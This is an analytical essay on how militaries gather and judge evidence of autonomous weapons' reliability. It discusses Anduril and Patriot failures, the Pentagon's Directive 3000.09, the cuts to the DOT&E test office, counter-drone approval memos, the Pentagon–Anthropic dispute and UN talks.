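Newer weapons have also had well-publicised failures, mostly in trials. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (November 2025) described setbacks at Anduril, the maker of the Altius drone. That May, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post retelling the story, says crews were towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. It implies that all 30 failed, while TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and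 combat, WSJ reports* says more than a dozen did. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

In August a test of Anduril's Anvil, which is meant to stop hostile drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, dev.ua reports.

Anduril replied that failures are an intended part of testing, which is a fair point but not a complete answer. A company that tests its products hard will have more failures to report, so a list of failures is weak evidence about reliability unless it also gives the number of trials. The boats may have stopped by design, since idling is a sensible response to a fault on an empty sea, though it is dangerous among other ships at night.

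The reply does not cover what Anduril told the military. Navy personnel said in their follow-up report that the company's representatives had misguided the military, which, if true, is more worrying than the stall.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine ought to provide far more evidence than a few trials. To cope with jamming, engineers have developed software that takes over from a drone's pilot for the last stretch of the flight. Once the pilot marks a target on the screen, the software steers the drone towards it, even if the signal disappears. Such a drone is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person picked the target. A high hit rate would show that the software steers well, but not that it could be trusted to choose what to attack.

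For *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, among others, and concluded that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots. Experience with these drones therefore provides little evidence of how they would perform without that help.

Even the record of a well-known drone, Anduril's Altius, is hard to interpret. Reuters reports that Anduril sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service stopped using them, but in March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more. These decisions are weak evidence of reliability because they don't show what share of launches hit their targets.

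DroneXL argues that Western drones have had little effect in the war, and cites a Ukrainian minister's statement that 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. That figure measures supply, so a delivery of 100 Altius drones, 0.01 per cent of a million, would look negligible even if every one had destroyed a tank.

### What combat records leave out

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing the result of every attempt, and in combat many results are unknown. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones whose software steers them in the last part of the flight. Video shows 30 hits and 20 misses, and the other 50 drones lose their signal before impact. The unit could accurately report that 60 per cent of the drones with known results hit their targets, but the real rate for all 100 could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent. The problem is worst for this type of software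 because its main purpose is to keep working after the signal is lost.

Conditions can also hide the effect of autonomy. Imagine that drones steered by pilots hit 50 per cent of the time in light jamming and 10 per cent in heavy jamming, while self-steering drones hit 55 and 40 per cent. If the unit sensibly sends most of its self-steering drones where the jamming is heavy, the totals might look like this:

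| | Launches in light jamming | Launches in heavy jamming | Total hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by pilots | 80 | 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Self-steering at the end | 20 | 80 | 43 of 100 |

The software quadruples the hit rate in heavy jamming, although it appears to make almost no difference overall. A unit that saved its self-steering drones for easy targets would overestimate the software's effect.

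Even when people see the result, they may disagree about what happened. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still reviewing the dispute over Patriot's 1991 record eight years later, in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). The claims for 2003 are stronger because other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements well enough to confirm them. When a drone flies into a wood, no other sensors observe the strike, and if it hits a farmer's lorry, the unit may record a destroyed military vehicle.

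Armies and manufacturers also choose what to publish, and early reports can be wrong. In March 2003 an American spokesperson said that every Patriot fired so far had been the new PAC-3 missile. Batteries had fired only four PAC-3s, at two Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's later report, *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Anyone who believed the first statement would have credited the new missile with the older one's successes. Critics also choose what to report. DroneXL quoted an Army officer on the Ghost X drone's trouble with extreme cold, but according to Reuters the same officer also said that the drone had shown "strong performance" in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions.

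Sometimes the people best placed to analyse combat records do not receive them. More than a year after the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's test office still had too little data to evaluate Patriot's performance there comprehensively. By the time such data arrive, a software update may have made them out of date.

### Records worth keeping

An army could fix much of this by having each weapon keep a log from the moment a soldier switches it on. The log should include the software version, the conditions, what the sensors recorded, how the software classified each object and what the operator did. It has to cover the times the weapon held fire, since those records provide most of the evidence about wrongful engagements. If pilots' complaints were accurate, a record of every friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries locked on to would have given the Army hundreds of warnings to study, rather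 than only two downed aircraft.

A weapon that destroys itself also destroys its log, so it has to transmit the essential data beforehand. Investigators could check a random sample of the launches that remain unexplained, using another drone, satellite images or a site visit. If they checked 50 out of 500 and found 20 hits, they could estimate that about 40 per cent of the 500 had hit, give or take 14 percentage points. The estimate would be unreliable if the unit chose which 50 to check.

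The investigators should not work for the unit or the manufacturer, and they need to hear from local people, who may be the only ones who know who was in the lorry. All of this is hard to do under fire. An enemy could also learn a lot from a captured log, so the army would have to encrypt the log and keep the totals secret for a time.

### Starting early, under human control

If experience is so valuable, that is a reason to get it soon. Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, who both worked on the US Army's vehicle programmes, argued in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (2021) that the Army should put robotic combat vehicles into its units before the vehicles could drive and find targets by themselves.

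Wallace and Mills were responding to a tabletop exercise run in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In the exercise, an infantry company with robotic vehicles attacked a defended position in the Baltic states of the 2030s. In one round, soldiers steered the vehicles remotely, needed a clear line of sight to them and could control only two from each control vehicle. In another, the vehicles found and attacked targets by themselves. A journalist concluded that armies should use only crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. Wallace and Mills thought the comparison unfair because the autonomous vehicles in the game "never failed to do what the players wanted".

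Wallace and Mills argue mainly that soldiers need years to learn how to use a new kind of equipment. The Army began using night-vision devices early in the Vietnam War and needed decades to become as good at night fighting as it is now. Engineers also need data from soldiers, who handle vehicles very differently than engineers do. And since nobody agrees on what "full autonomy" means, an army that waits for it may wait forever. Wallace and Mills note that Russia tried its Uran-9 armed ground robot in Syria, where it performed poorly, and then began improving it.

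They compare this to lifts, which people in the nineteenth century were afraid to use until attendants operated them. But nervous passengers could take the stairs, whereas a soldier cannot refuse to serve beside a robot, and the people on a passing bus don't know that they are helping an army to learn. The strongest objection to early fielding is that these people suffer from the mistakes the army learns from.

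Wallace and Mills answer that waiting also harms people, because soldiers will keep investigating chemical attacks and breaching obstacles under fire until robots can do those two jobs for them. This is a good reason to field robots early, but a much weaker reason to let them choose targets, since a remotely controlled robot can do those two jobs as well.

Patriot had been in service for about 20 years by 2003. Hawley writes that its developers and users drifted into greater autonomy, as each upgrade moved the crew a little further from controlling the weapon towards merely supervising it. Gradual fielding gave the Army plenty of experience, but no one ever had to decide whether that experience justified the next increase in autonomy.

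### Steps for the road vehicle

Each increase should therefore be a separate decision that requires its own evidence. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) explains that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it takes someone to correct it. In the worst case, it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. At each step, the army can correct failures sooner by keeping a person in the loop, and it can limit the damage more simply by loading only two shells.

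For the road vehicle, the steps might be:

| What the vehicle may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|
| Record what it would attack, with its gun locked | Fewer than one wrong choice in 1,000 varied civilian encounters, and at least nine in ten tanks recognised on the range |
| Propose targets, with a soldier approving every shot | The same results in service, and soldiers who reject wrong proposals even at the end of a long watch |
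| Fire automatically with two shells aboard, while military police keep civilians off the road | Operators who stop staged errors in time, and an explanation for every near miss |
| Fire automatically on the open road | – |

The second step is especially informative because every wrong proposal shows what the vehicle would have done in automatic mode, while the soldier can still prevent the attack. But soldiers who have approved hundreds of correct proposals may stop checking them, which is another example of automation bias. To test for this, trainers should sometimes lock the gun and insert a false target. The log must also record the software's choice before the soldier responds, or his corrections will make the software seem more reliable than it is.

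The last step may never be justified. If an army would accept one wrongful engagement in ten years on a road with 200 civilian vehicles a day, it needs about 2.2 million encounters without a mistake. Five hundred vehicles with locked guns and ten encounters a day each would take more than 14 months to reach that number, and the software could not change during that time.

That conflicts with Wallace and Mills's wish to improve the software quickly in response to soldiers' comments. *Machine Failing* agrees with them that early feedback is valuable, and blames many of Patriot's problems on a process in which users tried the system only when it was too late to change the design. Its example of a better process is the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which Air Force programmers fixed within 12 hours when it struggled with the number of flights. The study acknowledges that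 mistakes in that software had different consequences. Engineers could update the road vehicle just as often during the first two steps, when it cannot fire by itself, and then freeze the version they want to take further.

The army also needs rules for returning every vehicle of a type to the second step after a wrongful engagement, a software update or a new enemy disguise, until investigators know whether the old evidence still applies. Crews have to practise this change, including the exact words of the orders. In 2003 the Patriot batteries had gone back to a more cautious procedure, but they still shot down the F/A-18 because an officer did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do.

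## What evidence militaries require before fielding, and who checks it

Patriot crews gradually went from controlling their weapon to supervising it, and no one had to decide whether experience justified the change. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 now requires senior officials to decide whether to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It specifies what kinds of evidence they should look for but leaves them to judge how much is enough.

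### The tests in the directive

The Department of Defense requires the armed services to test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however it buys them. They must check a weapon's hardware and software, then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour, attack the software as a hacker would and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The imagined assurance case for the road vehicle would not meet these rules, because its targets did not hide or shoot back.

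After the first operational test, the services continue to collect data and test later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. If engineers give the road vehicle a new operating state, such as driving to a wood by itself, testers have to find out how it behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon passes from one state to another may require a new operational test of the whole system. The F/A-18 was lost in 2003 after such a transition, when moving a launcher from standby to ready in automatic mode fired a missile. Much of this testing happens only as the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, directs, so that office needs people who understand the weapon.

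### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials at each stage unless it is exempt. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, from sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels
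- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Exempt weapons, other than semi-autonomous ones, may select only equipment as targets, though a crewed tank counts as equipment. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

Exempting weapons that protect bases from senior approval makes sense because a person may be too slow to stop a volley of missiles. But Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify, so the Army might not need senior approval if it proposed Patriot today, even though the system killed three friendly airmen. The time pressure that justifies the exemption also left the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado little chance to notice its mistake.

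The road vehicle would need approval because it guards a road rather than a base or a crewed vehicle. It might not need approval if the army described its job as protecting an uncrewed supply truck parked beside the same road. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed.

A lot therefore depends on how the weapon's owners say they intend to use it. Tan points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in service only because doctrine and policy restrict them. For example, Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. However, an order is a weaker safeguard than a technical limit built into the weapon,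 because another order can reverse it.

Tan also describes a case in which the directive gives no clear answer. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for tanks that might belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. If they are, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons.

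An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving the road vehicle to a checkpoint in a town would surely require one. Retraining its software with a few more pictures of tractors might not, although this could change how it treats buses. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so soldiers can try out a weapon long before officials decide whether to field it.

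In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if any official who takes part in it requests a waiver. The separate testing rules and the law of war still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on the waiver, and testers are likely to have had the least time when the need is urgent.

### What the reviewers must find

The officials have to verify a different list of points at each stage.

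| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | The services have demonstrated this with the weapon's actual controls, procedures and training |
| Time and area | The weapon will attack within the intended limits, or else break off or ask its operator | – |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use take account of people and things that are not targets | – |
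| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in the surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There are plans to establish reliability in realistic conditions | Tests assess reliability in realistic conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Crews | – | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
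| AI principles | There are plans to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The list combines the two usual answers about trust, because reviewers have to look at both test results and design features, such as clear screens and limits on where the weapon can operate. They also have to consider whether soldiers can use the weapon properly.

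The directive is weakest on reliability. Before development, test plans must aim for a standard that fits the harm a mistake could do. Before fielding, officials must verify that the tests assess reliability in a way that fits that harm. Read literally, the second requirement covers whether testers measured reliability, not how good the result must be. An official could hardly approve a weapon with terrible results, because the directive elsewhere requires "sufficient confidence" that it will work. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of trials or level of statistical confidence.

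One group of officials could approve the road vehicle after 299 encounters without a mistake, while another could insist on 2,995. Both could say that they followed the directive, even though the first group is prepared to risk an error rate ten times as high.

There is a good case against setting one acceptable error rate for all weapons. A missile that attacks radars at sea meets few civilians, while the road vehicle may meet 200 a day, so the same error rate would do very different amounts of harm. The directive tells the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so other documents could contain numbers. It would be better still to require the officials to record, for each weapon, the error rate they accept, the conditions it applies to and how confident they are that the weapon meets it. Testers would then know how many trials to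 run, and a later official could tell whether the weapon had fallen below its standard.

The phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgement has no agreed definition. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

Outsiders can't see how officials have applied any of this. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the seven years it had existed. When the group asked about it in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. Officials may have approved no weapons, or several in secret. The Pentagon has reason to keep the reviews secret, since they could show an enemy where a weapon is weak,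 but it could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers without revealing those weaknesses.

### The update that was due in September

The Pentagon's technology chief had already called for a new version of the directive when the president ordered one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year after that. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

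A new version might emphasise the same things as the memorandum, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and sets no minimum for it. Intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A common method could make it easier to compare two weapons, but somebody would still have to decide what result is good enough.

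NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This criticism is fair, though the directive does set some requirements, such as showing that the AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it. A new version could add testing protocols or drop some of the reviews that delay weapons.

### Lawyers and the British rules

Most of the world's governments have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own policies require legal reviews of new and modified weapons.

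The lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. A lawyer can judge a rifle largely apart from the soldier who will aim it, but the road vehicle does its own aiming, so the lawyer has to know how often it mistakes a bus for a tank, and in what weather. The legal review therefore depends on the same trials as the officials' decision and can be no more reliable than those trials.

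The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate either. A lawyer might reasonably find the road vehicle lawful on a road that military police have closed to civilians, but unlawful in automatic mode at a busy checkpoint. A weapon could meet this legal minimum and still make more mistakes than a sensible commander would accept.

Britain did ratify the protocol, so its legal reviews are a treaty obligation, and military lawyers carry them out. Since 2022, British policy has also required human involvement, appropriate to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, covers military AI from office software to weapons. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for using AI safely and ethically.

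The American directive uses a definition to decide which weapons need review by the most senior officials, while the British rules adjust the scrutiny to the risk. The British approach should make it less tempting to argue that a drone swarm is only semi-autonomous. But it spreads decisions among more offices, and "appropriate to the context" is no easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment". A British official deciding on the road vehicle would still have to choose between 299 trials and 2,995.

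### A smaller test office

Vague standards matter less if someone competent and independent examines the evidence. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress set up in 1983, has done this for major American weapons. The services usually run the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, judges the results and reports to Congress. DOT&E repeatedly found faults in the F-35's software that the developers had not yet fixed.

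In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that hindered rapid weapons deployment. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

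The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list at the time and later removed 90 of them. Staff told auditors that some had ended or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. If it added no others, 83 remained, or about 2.8 for each civilian position, compared with 1.6 for each civilian employee before the cuts. These ratios are only a rough guide to the workload because they include administrative staff and leave out military staff.

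*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, and some had to assess kinds of weapons they knew little about. Breaking Defense adds that the office lost expertise in electronic warfare. This loss matters particularly for autonomous weapons, because jamming is one of the main reasons for buying them. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff lost some of the secure space they needed to discuss classified weapons.

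Staff warned the auditors that soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They also feared that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These are the opinions of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and the auditors did not count any faults that the office had missed. Such a count would be hard to make because missed faults usually appear only in service. But the staff's reasoning is sound, and the directive gives the office a lot of work. The office must set standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, judge whether the weapons on its list have met them, and direct tests of later changes.

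Hegseth is right that independent checks can duplicate work, and an office that reviewed every minor programme would waste money. But it is unclear whether DOT&E's 30 civilians can still find the important faults. In June 2026 the office was analysing its workload in response to a congressional inquiry. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of middle-tier programmes by law, and whether DOT&E's power to decide its own staffing is enough to meet Congress's expectations.

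### Ten AI projects

The same auditors looked at the Pentagon's AI projects in October 2026. They surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), by the Arizona public radio station KJZZ. These included tools that identify battlefield targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. The auditors compared the ten projects with six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo.

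Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be reassuring, because a team that has found no risks in a targeting tool has probably not searched thoroughly.

Ten projects are too few to support firm conclusions about the other 300. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the share of officials who did not know about monitoring could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might not have planned for monitoring yet. The tenets are also guidance, not binding rules. But Directive 3000.09 does require a monitoring system before an autonomous weapon goes into service, so any of these projects that becomes part of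 such a weapon will need one.

Officials said that access to people who understood the guidelines would help. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had authority from 2023 to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with their recommendations to address the shortage and define more clearly what the office overseeing AI is responsible for.

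### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon had fewer people to check weapons, but it wanted them to approve some weapons faster. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that stop drones, after a series of drone flights over American bases. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not "accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

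ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo requires officials to use test results and approvals that another service or agency has already obtained. They must grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so that soldiers can use a weapon before the paperwork is complete. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

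Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also removed a sentence assigning a particular Pentagon lawyer to help coordinate a review before fielding. Lawyers still send their completed reviews to the department's general counsel by another route, so the removal may only change how the process is organised.

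Reusing test data can save a lot of time without weakening the evidence. If the Army has run 2,995 encounters with a weapon in 75 days, the Navy learns little by running the same ones. But the Navy needs to know that the weapon, its settings and its surroundings are the same. A gun that reliably hits small drones over an empty desert might also hit them beside an airport, but there its crew would have to worry about airliners and where the bullets land. The memo's rule on safety reviews allows for this. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that services may skip a review only for the same system, configuration and use. ExecutiveGov describes the memo's more general rule on test data as helping commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone can turn up in very different places.

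Interim approval can also be a good way to gain experience. The steps suggested for the road vehicle, with two shells aboard on a closed road, amount to an interim approval with strict conditions. Interim approval goes wrong when it has no end date, or when officials keep renewing it because the weapon has become too useful to withdraw. Many counter-drone weapons protect bases under an operator's supervision, so they may be exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09. For those weapons, the ordinary reviews that the memo speeds up may be the main check.

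### Who decides what is good enough

Officials who count delay as a risk have a serious argument. If tanks attack while the road vehicle is still being tested, soldiers it could have saved may die. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such an attack during three more months of testing, and the vehicle would save 20 soldiers in it. Delay would then lead to two deaths on average. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the vehicle has an undiscovered fault that would kill 30 people on a bus. Fielding it now would lead to 1.5 deaths on average, so the army should go ahead.

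If the chance of a fault is 10 per cent, however, fielding now loses three lives and the army should wait. An official who has seen only a few tests cannot tell 5 per cent from 10. Counting delay as a risk is therefore sensible, but it makes good test results more valuable because the decision depends on them. The official may also have another option, such as fielding the vehicle at once while keeping civilians off the road.

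The memo creates incentives that are less balanced than its argument. An official who refuses a counter-drone weapon has to justify the decision to a task force that exists to speed such weapons up, while the Pentagon's announcement mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore approve it. This is the best reason to let people whose careers don't depend on the weapon entering service judge the test results. Independent testers have a bias too, because nobody blames them when soldiers die waiting for a weapon. They should judge the evidence and leave the final decision to someone who is accountable both for harm caused by the weapon and for harm caused by delay.

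Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 that the debate over autonomous weapons should move from "meaningful human control" to "meaningful human certification". People in combat are tired, rushed and often badly informed, so a person's approval of an attack may add little protection. She would rather have humans certify, through rigorous testing, that a weapon does its job better than people do.

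The Patriot cases support her doubts about control, since the crews had the power to stop both shots and did not. But certification needs a measured error rate for soldiers, to show that the machine does better, and a certifier with enough staff and independence to refuse approval. Armies largely lack both. Even in civil aviation, which has long experience of certification, the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed. A certificate would also apply only to the tested conditions. It could replace hurried approval of every shot, but a commander would still have to decide each day whether conditions on the road resemble those tested.

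The argument over who decides how reliable a weapon must be became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed about using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also objected to mass surveillance of Americans.

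The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. It said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. In June, an official similarly said that its AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reported. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

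An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models. The June presidential memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend.

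Each side had a point that the other did not really answer. A weapon is less reliable if its supplier can switch it off during a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how to fight. But a machine may not be good enough for a use that is lawful, and a court ruling on the blacklisting does not settle whether it is. Amodei's statement was a supplier's warning and gave no error rate for any weapon, so it does not count as a test result. It should still be taken seriously, because suppliers rarely warn customers against using their products. The natural way to settle the matter would be to test a complete weapon under the directive's rules and have independent testers judge the results.

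### The talks at the United Nations

No international body checks a military's decision to field an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including the existing duty to review the legality of new weapons and the principle that assessing and reducing risks should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying them.

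The 2019 principles aren't legally binding, and they don't specify which tests to run, how many mistakes are acceptable or who should review the results. A government could follow them by assessing the road vehicle's risks and having its lawyers approve it, then put it on the road after forty encounters. The United Nations wanted a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Tan found in July 2026 that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. A common testing standard would be even harder to agree on, because sharing test results would show other governments how to fool a country's weapons.
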